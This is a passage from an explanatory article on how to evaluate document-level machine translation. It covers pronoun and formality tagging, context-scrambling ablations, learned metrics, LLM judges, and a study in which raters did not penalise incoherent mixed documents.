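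Except for ellipsis, these words are not rare. German has 12 pronouns per 100 sentences, more than twice the density in the earlier worked example (150 in 3,000 sentences). French has so many partly because its list also includes the translations of "we", "this" and "that".

However, a tag does not prove that a word depends on context. The native speakers checked only whether each tag fitted its definition. In German, the average P-CXMI was 0.068 for tagged pronouns and 0.038 for formality, but only 0.003 for lexical cohesion, which is below the average for all words. A word that comes up for the fourth time in a talk often has one obvious translation, which a sentence-level system will choose without context. Fewer words therefore need context than the table suggests, perhaps far fewer for lexical cohesion.

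### What the tagged words revealed

MuDA scores a system on each tag with an F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall for the tagged words.

Fernandes and colleagues compared small sentence-level and context-aware Transformers for all 14 languages. They gave the context-aware models either their own translations of the earlier sentences or the reference translations, which a system in use would not have. With reference translations as context, these models had the highest BLEU score in 13 languages, but the sentence-level models had the highest COMET score in nine. When the context-aware models used their own translations, they gained BLEU in seven languages and lost it in the other seven. An evaluator couldn't tell from these scores alone whether the context had helped.

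On the tagged words, the context-aware models often did significantly better on formality and ellipsis, but not on lexical cohesion or verb forms. The German results include a larger model that the researchers had first trained on a big collection of single sentences (all scores are out of 100):

| German model and context | BLEU | COMET | Formality | Pronouns | Lexical cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
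| Small, none | 28.0 | 18.4 | 60.7 | 61.3 | 76.2 |
| Small, own translations | 28.2 | 18.5 | 63.9 | 61.4 | 73.6 |
| Small, reference | 28.6 | 18.9 | 66.1 | 62.4 | 73.7 |
| Large, none | 36.1 | 52.6 | 64.2 | 63.3 | 77.3 |
| Large, own translations | 35.9 | 53.4 | 64.0 | 63.5 | 77.6 |
| Large, reference | 36.7 | 54.3 | 69.2 | 66.5 | 79.6 |

The small model's formality score rose by 3.2 points when it used its own translations as context, while its BLEU score rose by 0.2 and its pronoun score hardly improved. The large model barely improved on the three tags in the table until it received the reference translations.

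Part of that last gain may come from the scoring. If the system uses the polite *Sie* throughout a talk where the reference uses the informal *du*, its choice may be just as good, but it never matches the reference. Once the system has the reference's earlier sentences, it can copy *du* from them. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that exact-word matching penalises valid alternatives, as APT also does, and suggest accepting synonyms.

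Some differences are too small to interpret, because each result comes from one training run. Scores for ellipsis are especially unstable. The small German model's score fell from 38.7 without context to 29.6 with the reference as context, but only 19 words in the German test set are tagged as ellipsis.

These are older systems, and Fernandes and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to language models trained on long documents. But anyone can run the tagger on newer output, and the disagreement between BLEU and COMET is a good reason to do so.

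### An ordinary metric on part of the test set

A simpler approach is to compute a familiar metric on only the sentences that contain the phenomenon. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt did this with the sentences in ContraPro, all of which contain a relevant pronoun. For comparison, they also scored the sentence that follows each of these in the film. The second set has the same genre and characters but probably fewer pronouns that need context.

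The table shows COMET scores, multiplied by 100, for four of their English–German systems.

| English–German system | Sentences with the pronoun | Sentences that follow |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level | 21.4 | 31.4 |
| Context-aware, passages from parallel data | 26.0 | 34.1 |
| Context-aware, passages from both | 27.8 | 33.9 |
| Context-aware, passages from back-translated data | 32.4 | 34.7 |

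The best context-aware system beat the sentence-level one by 11.1 points (before rounding) on the pronoun-rich sentences and by 3.3 on those that follow. For French, the differences were 4.4 and 1.1. On the English–German news and general-text set from 2022, the same two systems differed by only 0.5 points.

The two systems were trained separately, so the 11.1-point gain does not isolate the effect of adding context. Some of the gain may come from better translation in general. The following sentences give a rough idea of how much, and the remaining 7.8 points are better evidence that context helped with the pronouns.

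The three context-aware systems score within a point of each other on the following sentences. On the pronoun-rich ones, the best system scores 4.6 and 6.4 points higher than the other two, in line with its much higher generative accuracy. COMET can detect these differences without the earlier sentences because its input includes the reference, which contains the correct pronoun.

A system's COMET score is the average of its sentence scores, so it is easy to calculate how a subset affects the total. If a share s of the sentences gains g₁ points and the rest gain g₂, the overall gain is

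s × g₁ + (1 − s) × g₂

If the pronoun subset makes up 5% of the sentences and gains 11.1 BLEU points while the rest gain 3.3, the overall gain is 3.7. The large improvement on pronouns would therefore add only 0.4 points to the overall gain.

Post and Junczys-Dowmunt could not do the same for the news sets because they did not know which sentences needed context. They suspect that few do, and they consider finding them automatically a hard problem in itself.

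### Grading how far back a passage refers

MuDA's tags are all-or-nothing: a word has one or it does not. In September 2026, Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *Discourse Dependency*, proposed a graded measure, DDP, based on how far back a sentence refers. It needs only the English source and follows two rules:

1. For the name of a person, organisation or place, count the sentences back to its first mention. A first mention counts as 0.
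2. For a pronoun, count back to the most recent name or noun that fits in gender and number. If it is a name, add that name's own distance from its first mention. If nothing fits, count 1.

The sentence's DDP is the largest of these distances. For example, in the passage "Anna arrived. She looked tired. The waiter greeted her. Anna sat down. He brought her tea," the "he" in the last sentence refers to the waiter, mentioned two sentences earlier. "Her" refers to "Anna" one sentence earlier, and that mention is three sentences after her first, so the distance is 4, which is also the sentence's DDP.

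Kim and colleagues checked DDP against 80 documents in which people had marked the coreference links. DDP was below the distance calculated from those links in 86.4% of passages, equal to it in 12.8% and above it in 0.8%. They conclude that a passage with a high DDP needs distant context.

That conclusion is too strong, because DDP measures the distance to the first mention even when a later one would be enough. In the example, "Anna sat down" comes directly before the last sentence and already explains "her". In a novel that names its heroine on every page, the values will keep rising as the book goes on. The check against human annotation cannot detect this problem, because it also uses the most distant link.

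With that reservation, DDP gives a rough picture of two recent test sets. In WMT24++, an extended version of the 2024 WMT test set, the average DDP is 3.8 for social media, 9.7 for news and 52.8 for literature. In the WMT25 set, whose literary texts are much longer, the averages for the same genres are 21.3, 10.6 and 222.6. Most passages have low values, and in the English–Korean part of WMT24++, 44.5% of the 849 passages have a DDP of 0.

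Kim and colleagues then tested whether six language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, make good use of context when they revise draft translations from English into Korean. The context ranged from none to the whole document. Professional translators ranked the models' revisions alongside revisions by human professionals, and the researchers converted the ranks to a scale from 1 to 4.

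On passages with a DDP below 15, the human revisions did not differ significantly from those by models given the five preceding passages as context. At 15 and above, the translators rated the human revisions 0.35 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52) and preferred them in 60% of cases. XCOMET, a learned metric, showed no difference on the same passages. The translators generally preferred the model revisions made with five passages of context to those made with the whole document.

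The gap between human and model revisions grew with DDP across all 498 passages (correlation 0.28), so the result does not depend on the cut-off at 15. But the correlation may partly reflect genre. The highest DDP values are mostly in literature, and this test pools the genres, so the models may just be worse at revising fiction. Comparing high and low DDP values within the literary texts would be more convincing.

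### Combining the counts into one document score

In *BLONDE*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2021) tried to build such counts into a general metric. They first had professional translators classify errors in English machine translations of Chinese web novels. Of 2,632 sentences, 51.3% had an error visible in the sentence itself, and 71.9% had one that involved the surrounding text. Inconsistent names, inconsistent tenses and omitted pronouns were among the most common errors.

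The BlonDe metric counts names, verb forms, pronouns and discourse markers, which are words such as "however" and "so" that connect sentences. It compares types rather than exact words, so two past-tense verbs in the output match two different past-tense verbs in the reference. BlonDe calculates precision and recall for each category, takes the geometric mean of each across categories, and combines the two means into an F-measure.

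These categories alone would give a perfect score to "Qiao scrunched her brows together" where the reference has "Qiao lifted her heavy eyelids". BlonDe therefore also includes n-grams as categories.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the metric with two translations of a short passage about a woman named Qiao. The first is worded much like the reference, but it mistakenly switches to the present tense, refers to Qiao as a man and changes her name to Joe. The second avoids these mistakes. BLEU scores them 41.5 and 35.9, while BlonDe scores them 17.4 and 59.8.

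In a larger comparison, people rated blocks of five sentences. Their accuracy ratings correlated at 0.417 with BlonDe and 0.343 with BLEU. When raters saw isolated sentences, the correlations were 0.350 and 0.325. The improvement is modest, and Jiang and colleagues tested BlonDe only on Chinese–English novels.

Because the score is a geometric mean, one category can lower it sharply on a short text. When scored on the four discourse categories without n-grams, the first translation of the Qiao passage gets only 7.6, mostly because it has neither of the reference's two discourse markers. Without that category, the same formula would give about 53.

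BlonDe gives pronouns far more weight than BLEU does. If its total is an equally weighted geometric mean of four discourse categories and four n-gram lengths, doubling the pronoun score raises the total by about 9%, because the eighth root of 2 is 1.09. But the pronoun category includes every "he", "she", "it" and "they", and a sentence-level system may already get most of these right, so better cross-sentence coreference would seldom double the pronoun score.

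The total also hides which category improved. When Jiang and colleagues looked at the categories separately, their context-aware system was significantly better than their sentence-level one on pronouns and names, but not on verb forms or discourse markers.

### Faulty tags and biased subsets

False tags make a gain look smaller. If a fraction p of the tagged words belongs to the phenomenon and results on the other words do not change, a gain of g points appears as p × g. MuDA's Korean ellipsis tags have 26% precision, so an improvement of 20 points would appear as about five.

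Missed words distort the score more when they differ from the words the program finds. A coreference program is more likely to find an antecedent when the link is obvious, so a subset that relies on it may contain too many easy pronouns. A high score on that subset would then exaggerate how well the translation system handles the pronouns left out. Checking a sample of tags by hand does not reveal this, because the missed words are not in the sample, so the evaluator also has to read some untagged text.

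Evaluators introduce a more serious bias when they choose the subset after seeing the translations. Suppose an old and a new system each translate 60 of the same 100 pronouns correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If an evaluator keeps only the 40 pronouns that the old system got wrong, the new system will get about 24 of them right. The old system then scores 0% on this subset and the new one about 60%, although they are equally accurate on the full set.

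Selecting passages where the outputs differ most is less harmful because it does not favour either system, but it exaggerates how much they differ in ordinary text. Kim and colleagues chose documents for human rating this way, so 33% of the passages in their main comparison had a DDP of at least 15, compared with 25% in the full set.

P-CXMI could introduce a similar bias. If evaluators selected the words that context made more probable for one model and then tested the same model on them, that model would almost certainly show a benefit from context. MuDA and DDP avoid this bias because MuDA's rules use only the source and the reference, and DDP uses only the source. Evaluators can therefore fix the subset before any system translates the text.

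## Removing or scrambling the context to see whether the gain depends on it

A score for a fixed subset of words shows what improved but not why. Some of the context-aware systems in the contrastive tests gained BLEU without choosing pronouns much better, so something other than context may have helped them. To test whether a gain depends on context, evaluators keep the model and the test sentences the same and change only the context.

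### What each comparison isolates

Using a single model rules out differences in size and training, which can affect a comparison between two systems. The usual comparisons are as follows:

- True context against no context measures what the earlier sentences add. CXMI makes the same comparison with probabilities.
- True context against shuffled sentences, or sentences from another document, tests whether the content matters. The model still receives ordinary text of the usual length.
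- True context against random words tests whether the model reacts to the context at all.
- True context against the same text with a different antecedent tests whether the pronoun depends on that noun.

Researchers can also train a system with irrelevant context. If it beats the sentence-level system by as much as a system trained with true context does, there is little reason to attribute the gain to the content of the earlier sentences.

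### Coherent and scrambled documents

In *Analysing concatenation approaches to document-level NMT in two different domains*, Scherrer, Tiedemann and Loáiciga (2019) tested English–German systems in both directions on film subtitles and news. They gave each system the documents in their natural order, in shuffled order, and one sentence at a time. The table shows BLEU scores for a system that translates two sentences together and one that translates chunks of up to 100 words or pieces of words.

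| Test set and system | Sentence-level system | True context | Shuffled | No context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtitles into German, two sentences | 21.7 | 22.5 | 21.8 | 22.2 |
| Subtitles into German, chunks | 21.7 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 22.4 |
| Subtitles into English, chunks | 27.4 | 29.3 | 27.7 | 27.1 |
| News into German, two sentences | 39.3 | 39.6 | 39.1 | 39.4 |
| News into German, chunks | 39.3 | 39.0 | 38.6 | 39.0 |

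In the first row, the two-sentence system gained 0.8 BLEU over the sentence-level one but kept 0.5 of that without any context, so only 0.3 depended on having the previous sentence. In the third row, the whole gain of 1.9 disappeared without context. The news results hardly changed, partly because a chunk holds only about three news sentences but about ten subtitle lines.

A system with only a small gain can also depend strongly on context. Another system was given the reference translation of the previous German subtitle. It scored 22.0, only 0.3 above the sentence-level system, but lost 1.4 points when the context was wrong.

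Some drops of 0.3 BLEU were statistically significant on about 3,000 news sentences. A single model translates many sentences the same way each time, so the difference needed for significance is about half what it would be between two separately trained models.

Scherrer and colleagues also checked 200 pronouns from TED talks, accepting those that matched the reference and judging the rest by hand. The sentence-level and two-sentence systems trained on news each translated 108 correctly. But the two-sentence system correctly translated more of the 60 pronouns with an antecedent in an earlier sentence (30, compared with 23 for the sentence-level system) and fewer of the 60 with an antecedent in the same sentence (25, compared with 31). These differences may be due to chance, but they show that even a total for pronouns can hide a change in cross-sentence coreference.

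### Gains that survive the wrong context

In *Does Multi-Encoder Help?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied systems that process the context in a separate part of the network, called a context encoder. They trained and tested some with the true previous sentence, some with random words, and some with the same sentence every time. The table gives BLEU for one of their designs.

| Input to the context encoder | Chinese–English | French–English | English–German |
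|---|---|---|---|
| No context encoder | 18.0 | 36.5 | 28.9 |
| Previous sentence | 19.4 | 36.8 | 29.7 |
| Random words | 19.5 | 37.0 | 29.9 |
| One fixed sentence | 19.5 | 37.0 | 29.3 |

Random words worked at least as well as the true context, probably because of regularisation, which makes it harder for a model to memorise its training data so that it does better on new text. The usual method is dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Li and colleagues suggest that the context encoder has a similar effect by adding noise.

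Two further experiments support this. An English–German model trained on true context with stronger dropout scored 31.0 BLEU whether its context encoder was on or off during testing. In another design, the researchers replaced the context encoder with random noise during training. This raised BLEU from 30.2 to 30.9, slightly more than true context did (30.7). Most of the training sets had only 200,000 to 330,000 sentences, so memorisation was a serious problem. With up to five million sentences, the benefit of noise shrank.

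However, Li and colleagues measured only BLEU. Models trained with true and random context could have the same BLEU score and still differ greatly on pronouns. Appicharla, Gain and colleagues (2023) checked this with a similar design in *A Case Study on Context Encoding*. They trained one English–German model with the previous two sentences as context and another with two random sentences, then tested both on ContraPro with the true context. Each chose the right pronoun in 46% of cases.

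Appicharla and colleagues conclude that a model can learn about discourse even from random context. A simpler explanation is that neither model used the context. Sentence-level systems also score about 46% on ContraPro. When the antecedent was one sentence earlier, both models were right in 36% of cases, against 33% for guessing. The model trained on random context did better than the other model when the antecedent was more than three sentences away (68% against 62%), but most of those items need *es*, which it also got right more often.

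Kim, Tran and Ney (2019) show in *When and Why is Document-level Context Useful in Neural Machine Translation?* that the BLEU gain from context depends on the sentence-level baseline. With light dropout, context raised BLEU from 31.4 to 32.5 for English–Italian and from 28.9 to 30.3 for English–German. With stronger dropout, the sentence-level systems scored 33.7 and 32.3, slightly better than the context-aware systems at 33.5 and 32.0.

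They also looked for the causes of the original gains. Native-level speakers examined 1,625 sentences where the context-aware output needed fewer edits to match the reference. Only 122 of the improvements (7.5%) were related to the previous sentence. Of these, 23 involved coreference and 99 involved choosing a word that fitted the topic. Improvements related to the previous sentence made up 23% of the total for the Italian talks but only 3% for the German news.

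Even some of these cases are doubtful. In one of the two German coreference examples, the improvement is that *sagte der Präsident* replaces *so der Präsident*, but both are normal German for "the President said".

Kim, Tran and Ney argue that without a clear gain in BLEU, the number of improvements from context must be very small. That is a reasonable claim about how often context helps, but not about how much the improvements matter to readers. They also rightly warn that a large gain on a targeted test may affect few sentences in ordinary text.

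### The same model with and without context

In *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems*, Mohammed and Niculae (2024) give the clearest demonstration that BLEU can miss a gain from context. They trained small English–German Transformers on TED talks. One joined up to five earlier sentences to the current one, and the other used separate context encoders. Both were trained with varying amounts of context, including none, so an empty context was not an unfamiliar input.

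| System | BLEU, random words | BLEU, no context | BLEU, true context | ContraPro, no context | ContraPro, true context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level | – | 23.2 | – | 42% | – |
| Joined sentences | 20.2 | 23.4 | 23.3 | 45% | 58% |
| Separate encoders | 23.7 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 43% | 43% |

Adding true context to the joined-sentence model raised its pronoun accuracy by 13 points while its BLEU score fell by 0.1. The model had the same parameters in both tests, so differences in training cannot explain the gain. The model with separate encoders had the best BLEU score, so a developer choosing by BLEU would have picked it, even though its results didn't change with the context.

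### Language models

The comparison with another document is even more necessary for large language models, because earlier sentences and their translations also serve as examples of the task. *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (Mohammed and Niculae, 2024; published at a conference in 2025) compared nine language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters to a small context-aware Transformer and NLLB, a larger sentence-level translation model.

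The researchers gave the models five earlier sentences with human translations. They measured general quality on TED talks, where they replaced the context with sentences from another talk. They measured pronoun translation on the ContraPro subtitles, where they replaced only the antecedent, with a word of a different gender. The table shows some of the English–German results, with pronoun accuracy from the generative test.

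| Model | BLEU, no context | BLEU, other talk | BLEU, true context | Pronouns, no context | Pronouns, antecedent replaced | Pronouns, true context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Transformer | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.6 | 41.7% | 53.5% | 56.2% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 28.6 | 28.8 | 30.8 | 29.7% | 21.8% | 29.6% |
| TowerInstruct 13B | 28.4 | 28.0 | 29.1 | 30.8% | 27.8% | 32.2% |
| Llama-2 13B | 2.1 | 23.2 | 25.5 | 7.6% | 25.5% | 31.1% |

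Llama-2 gained 23.4 BLEU with true context, but sentences from an unrelated talk provided 21.1 of those points, so most of its gain came from seeing examples of translation. EuroLLM's gain of 2.2 almost disappeared with the unrelated talk, so it depended on the content of the context. EuroLLM may have copied the human translator's vocabulary from the earlier sentences, which would bring its output closer to the reference.

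EuroLLM did not improve on pronouns, and both the small Transformer and NLLB (41.6%, without context) beat every language model on them. Mohammed and Niculae therefore conclude that better document translation did not carry over to pronouns.

When the antecedent is replaced, the test still counts the original pronoun as correct, so a model that matches its pronoun to the new antecedent should lose accuracy. EuroLLM lost 7.8 points and the small Transformer only 2.7, although the Transformer was much better with true context. The Transformer may have relied on other clues to the original gender, such as an earlier pronoun or an article that the researchers had left in place.

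The conclusion also combines gains in general quality measured on talks with pronoun scores measured on subtitles, where several language models translated badly overall. True context lowered EuroLLM's COMET score on the subtitles from 61.5 to 43.7, so its pronoun errors may be part of a wider failure on these short lines rather than a specific weakness in coreference.

In a follow-up study, *Unlocking Latent Discourse Translation in LLMs Through Quality-Aware Decoding*, Mohammed, Niculae and Zerva (2025) used MuDA to score words in ordinary documents translated with and without five earlier sentence pairs as context. On TED talks in six languages, TowerInstruct 13B's average BLEU score was 21.0 in both conditions, but context raised its pronoun score from 51.3 to 62.0. On a collection of English–Portuguese documents, adding context lowered EuroLLM's BLEU score from 30.7 to 25.9 but raised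 its pronoun score from 33 to 40.

Those results are for greedy decoding, where the model writes the most probable next word or word piece at each step. The researchers also had each model produce 50 translations of a sentence and kept the one most similar to the rest. On the Portuguese documents, this raised TowerInstruct's pronoun score with context from 50 to 60. It also raised BLEU from 41.0 to 57.4, so some of the pronoun improvement may come from discarding generally bad translations. Because the study did not test context from other documents, it cannot separate the value of the true context from that of extra examples.

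All of these models are small by 2026 standards. In the experiment by Ataee and colleagues, GPT-4o scored highly on Bawden and colleagues' blocks, which shows that a stronger model can follow a change of antecedent, at least when asked to choose between two translations.

### Reading BLEU and accuracy together

The table below shows how to interpret a context-aware system's results. "Flat" means that the system, given true context, scores about the same as a sentence-level system, and "rising" means that it scores higher.

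| BLEU | Targeted accuracy | If scores stay the same with scrambled context | If scores fall with scrambled context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Flat | The system ignores the context, or the text seldom needs it | The system reads the context but does not benefit from it |
| Rising | Flat | The gain comes from regularisation, extra capacity or other training differences | Context helps with something else, such as vocabulary |
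| Flat | Rising | The system guesses better, for example by choosing *es* less often | Context helps with the phenomenon, and BLEU does not reflect it |
| Rising | Rising | The system is better in general | If only accuracy falls, context helps with the phenomenon and BLEU rose for another reason; if both fall, context may explain both |

EuroLLM's German results fit the second row because the BLEU gain depended on having context from the right talk. Mohammed and Niculae's joined-sentence model fits the third row, though the evidence comes from removing the context rather than scrambling it.

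### When a fall in the score is misleading

Scrambled context can harm a translation as well as remove a benefit. The joined-sentence model scored 23.3 BLEU with true context, 23.4 with no context, and 20.2 with random words as context. The 3.1-point drop from true to random context therefore came from the random words disrupting the translation, not from the loss of useful context. Llama-2 7B fell from 22.0 to 1.5 in the same kind of test.

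Removing context can also disrupt a model that has rarely translated a sentence alone. One of Scherrer and colleagues' German–English systems, which normally received three sentences, gained 3.3 BLEU when it received only one. Evaluators should therefore test the model both with no context and with real sentences from another document, and train it with varying amounts of context if possible.

A score that hardly falls is also ambiguous. Mohammed and Niculae interpret robustness to random words as a sign that models do not use context properly, but a good translator would also ignore nonsense and still use a helpful sentence. EuroLLM scored 27.9 BLEU with random words, close to its 28.6 without context, and still gained from the true context.

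A model may also appear to ignore context because the test rarely requires it. In Mohammed and Niculae's TED test set, MuDA tagged only 0.4% of the German words as context-dependent pronouns, compared with 2.4% in the ContraPro subtitles. On the tagged pronouns in the talks, the joined-sentence model scored 60, slightly below the sentence-level system's 62. On those in the subtitles, it scored 48 and the sentence-level system scored 39. *Diving Deep into Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation* (2020) similarly reports that context hardly improved the APT score on a news test set but improved it more on a set chosen for coreference, while the gain in BLEU was almost the same on both.

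## Whether learned metrics, language-model judges and human raters see what BLEU misses

A better score than BLEU could still miss gains on a specific phenomenon, such as pronoun translation, although using one would be much simpler than testing each phenomenon separately. The score might not distinguish the right pronoun from a wrong one. Or it might penalise the wrong pronoun in its own sentence, but averaging over the whole test set could make that penalty too small to notice. A more accurate metric solves only the first problem.

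### How learned metrics score a sentence

COMET uses a multilingual language model that represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers that also depends on the surrounding words. Vernikos, Thompson and Mathur (2022), in *Embarrassingly Easy Document-Level MT Metrics*, describe how it scores a sentence:

1. It runs the source sentence, the translation and the reference through the language model separately.
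2. It averages the lists for the words in each text, which leaves one list per text.
3. It combines these lists by subtraction and multiplication.
4. A small network uses the result to predict the rating that a person would give.

Vernikos and colleagues used a version of COMET that its developers had trained first on WMT ratings from 2015 to 2020, and then on scores calculated from errors that professional translators had marked. COMET-QE ("quality estimation") works the same way but without a reference translation.

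Google's MetricX also learns from human ratings, but it takes the texts together as one input and predicts an error score from 0 (perfect) to 25. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) presents the version Google entered at WMT that year.

A learned metric can score "the talks collapsed" as a close match for "the negotiations failed", so harmless paraphrases should cancel fewer real gains than they do in BLEU. But a system's score is still an average over all its sentences, and in the earlier worked example, at most 2% contain a corrected pronoun. To raise the average by one point on a 100-point scale, the corrections would have to raise the scores of those sentences by at least 50 points on average. This is why COMET could show a large gain on Post and Junczys-Dowmunt's pronoun-rich sentences and almost none on their news set.

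### Metrics that use earlier sentences

Most learned metrics score each sentence by itself. Like sentence-level translation systems, they don't receive the noun in an earlier sentence that determines a pronoun's gender, so without a reference they often cannot distinguish a correct pronoun from a wrong one.

Vernikos and colleagues added context without retraining the metric. They put the two previous sentences before the current one and run the whole passage through the language model, but average only the lists of numbers it produces for the words in the current sentence. Those lists reflect the earlier sentences too.

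One test of COMET-QE used contrastive pronoun sets and measured how often the metric gave the correct translation the highest score. The test also used a set by Bawden and colleagues in which context determines the meaning of an ambiguous word.

| Test items | COMET-QE | COMET-QE with context |
|---|---|---|
| ContraPro, antecedent in the same sentence | 78.2% | 80.5% |
| ContraPro, antecedent in another sentence | 40.9% | 72.6% |
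| ContraPro, all items | 48.4% | 74.2% |
| French pronouns (Bawden and colleagues) | 50.0% | 83.5% |
| French ambiguous words (Bawden and colleagues) | 50.0% | 68.0% |

Without context, COMET-QE did little better than guessing when the antecedent was in another sentence. Adding context fixed much of this, but the metric still scored a wrong pronoun above the correct one in more than a quarter of those cases. The earlier sentences were human translations, as in other contrastive tests, and the metric might do worse if a translation system had produced them.

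Researchers usually judge a metric by how well its scores for whole systems correlate with human scores. Adding context hardly improved COMET-QE by that measure. For English–German, Vernikos and colleagues report that the correlation rose from 0.694 to 0.724 on TED talks and from 0.711 to 0.733 on news, and neither difference was statistically significant. This correlation can therefore hide a metric's large gain on pronouns, just as BLEU can hide a translation system's.

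For metrics that use a reference, Vernikos and colleagues put the reference's earlier sentences in front of the system's current one, instead of the system's own. The resulting scores correlated better with human scores (for COMET, 0.659 against 0.630), probably because the system's earlier sentences contain more errors. But the metric then doesn't receive the noun the system chose. If the system wrote *Klinik* and correctly continued with *sie*, the metric evaluates *sie* after the reference's *Krankenhaus*. Vernikos and colleagues acknowledge that this method can't measure how well a system's sentences fit together.

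*SLIDE* (Raunak, Post and Kocmi, 2023) presents a metric of the same name that joins several consecutive sentences into a block, scores the block with an unmodified reference-free metric, then moves along the document and averages the scores. On 274 pairs of systems from WMT 2022, SLIDE with blocks of six sentences gave the higher score to the system that human annotators preferred in 84.3% of pairs. The underlying metric agreed with the annotators in 77.0% of pairs when it scored single sentences, BLEU in 70.8%, and a version of COMET with references in 83.9%. Six was the best of many settings, but even the worst ones beat the single-sentence version by about three points.

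These results concern general quality. Raunak and colleagues compared only systems that translate one sentence at a time, so their experiment does not show whether SLIDE would score a context-aware system higher for better pronouns, though they suspect it would. Longer blocks can also exceed the metric's limit of 512 words or pieces of words. With ten sentences per block, between 38% and 64% of blocks were too long, depending on the language pair, and the metric ignored the end of them.

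### Sensitivity to specific errors

Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022) apply contrastive tests to metrics in *ACES*, a set of 36,476 examples covering 68 kinds of error in 146 language pairs. Each example has a source sentence, a reference, a good translation and a bad one, and the metric should score the good one higher. For the pronoun examples, they took German machine translations and deleted the pronoun or replaced it with a wrong one.

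In some examples, the reference does not show which translation is correct. In one, the German source has *die Bäckerin*, a female baker, but the English reference has only "the baker". The metric has to score "the female baker" above "the male baker", which it can do only by using the source.

In *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets*, Moghe, Fazla and colleagues (2025) tested 47 metrics from WMT 2022 and 2023 on the ACES challenge set. Different families of metrics failed on different errors. Most metrics did not take the source into account and tended to give higher scores to translations that shared wording with the reference, so they partly kept BLEU's main weakness. In their 2024 preprint, Moghe and colleagues also report that language models prompted as evaluators did worse than metrics based on matching words.

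Newer language models are better at finding errors, but they still miss many. For *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) had professionals mark the errors in 225 translated test questions in nine languages, then asked language models to do the same. GPT-5.2 found 44% of the errors the professionals had marked. Its F1 score, which also penalizes false alarms, was 0.55, compared with 0.28 for the learned metric xCOMET and 0.13 to 0.23 for three other language models. Only one professional worked on each language, so it is unclear how closely two would have agreed.

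Thellmann and colleagues also tested the three weaker models on a cleaned part of ACES that includes 252 German items with a pronoun error. Mistral-Large found the most, marking 82% of these errors, counting markings that extended up to three words or word pieces too far. A more detailed prompt lowered this to 67% but improved its results on other kinds of error. Someone who tuned the prompt for those other errors could therefore make the judge worse at pronouns without noticing.

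A judge can also rank systems well without being good at scoring individual sentences. According to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025), large language models scored whole systems well, but older metrics that use a reference translation were better at scoring single sentences or short passages.

### Documents assembled from different translations

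Researchers often judge metrics against human ratings. At WMT, annotators see each translation within its document, so one would expect their ratings to reflect problems between sentences. Ahrii Kim and three colleagues tested this in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, published in September 2026, by assembling documents whose parts did not fit together.

Ten professional translators rated Korean translations of 23 English news, social media and literary documents (307 segments) from the WMT25 test set. The translations came from nine systems and one human translator. The raters used Error Span Annotation (ESA), WMT's usual method, in which they mark errors and then score each segment from 0 to 100. A document's score is the average of its segment scores.

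The annotators rated each translation under three conditions:

- **Isolated:** they saw one segment with nothing around it.
- **Coherent:** they saw a whole document from a single system.
- **Mixed:** they saw a whole document in its original order, but with segments from different systems.

Two annotators assessed each of the 3,070 translations in each of three conditions, producing 18,420 annotations. The researchers did not tell the annotators that some documents were mixed.

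Mixing causes obvious breaks in Korean, where the verb at the end of a sentence shows the level of politeness. One mixed passage goes from plain to formal polite to informal polite in three consecutive segments, with no reason for it in the English. Technical terms and the forms of names also change.

| | Isolated | Coherent | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 85.56 | 86.11 | 86.93 |
| Errors per segment | 2.36 | 2.31 | 2.37 |
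| Major errors per segment | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Segments with no marked error | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| Seconds spent per segment | 76 | 61 | 56 |

The mixed documents scored slightly higher than the coherent ones. The annotators did not mark more errors near the starts and ends of segments, where the breaks occur.

The researchers used an equivalence test because finding no significant difference would not have shown that the scores were equal. They started by assuming that the true difference was at least 3 points, the smallest difference they would consider important. They could reject this assumption if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely between −3 and +3. When they compared ratings by the same annotator, the coherent documents scored 1.00 point lower, with an interval from −2.05 to +0.04, so the scores counted as equivalent.

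Three points is a generous margin, since most neighbouring systems in the ranking differed by less. The interval itself is more convincing because it allows at most a very small penalty for incoherence, though the mixed documents could have scored up to two points higher.

The evidence on rankings is weaker. About one pair of systems in nine changed order between the coherent and mixed conditions, for a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.778. The researchers had set 0.667 as the minimum for acceptable agreement, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.539 to 0.911, so they could not rule out a correlation below that minimum. The pairs that changed order had nearly equal scores to begin with.

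### What the automatic metrics show

The researchers also ran 14 automatic metrics, including two that use GPT-4.1 as a judge, and report that all of them ranked the systems identically in both conditions. However, they publish rankings for only six metrics, all of which score one segment at a time. These metrics give a translation the same score regardless of the surrounding text, so we should expect identical rankings.

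The metrics that receive more than one segment provide a better test. Two of these are SLIDE and FALCON, which uses GPT-4.1 to assess whole documents on nine discourse criteria. Both gave the coherent and mixed documents almost the same average scores, which is good evidence that they did not detect the breaks.

The results for other document metrics are harder to interpret. The document version of COMET by Vernikos and colleagues adds context from the reference, so as published it cannot detect a clash between neighbouring translations. The document version of xCOMET cut off most of the text because of its 512-piece limit. The scores from the two document versions of MetricX differed by 0.6 and 0.7 points between conditions, and both versions passed the equivalence test with a margin of 3 points. Both would have failed with the 0.5-point margin that the researchers used for the ordinary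 versions.

### Whether the raters or the method missed the breaks

The annotators might have been unable to notice the mixing. To check this, the researchers showed three other people 102 pairs of passages, each with a coherent and a mixed version of the same six segments. They asked which version read like the work of one consistent translator. The raters picked the coherent version in 87.3% of trials (95% confidence interval 79.4% to 92.4%).

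*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* concludes that "what is blind is the protocol, not the annotator". On this reading, annotators notice incoherence, but segment-by-segment scoring gives them nowhere to record it.

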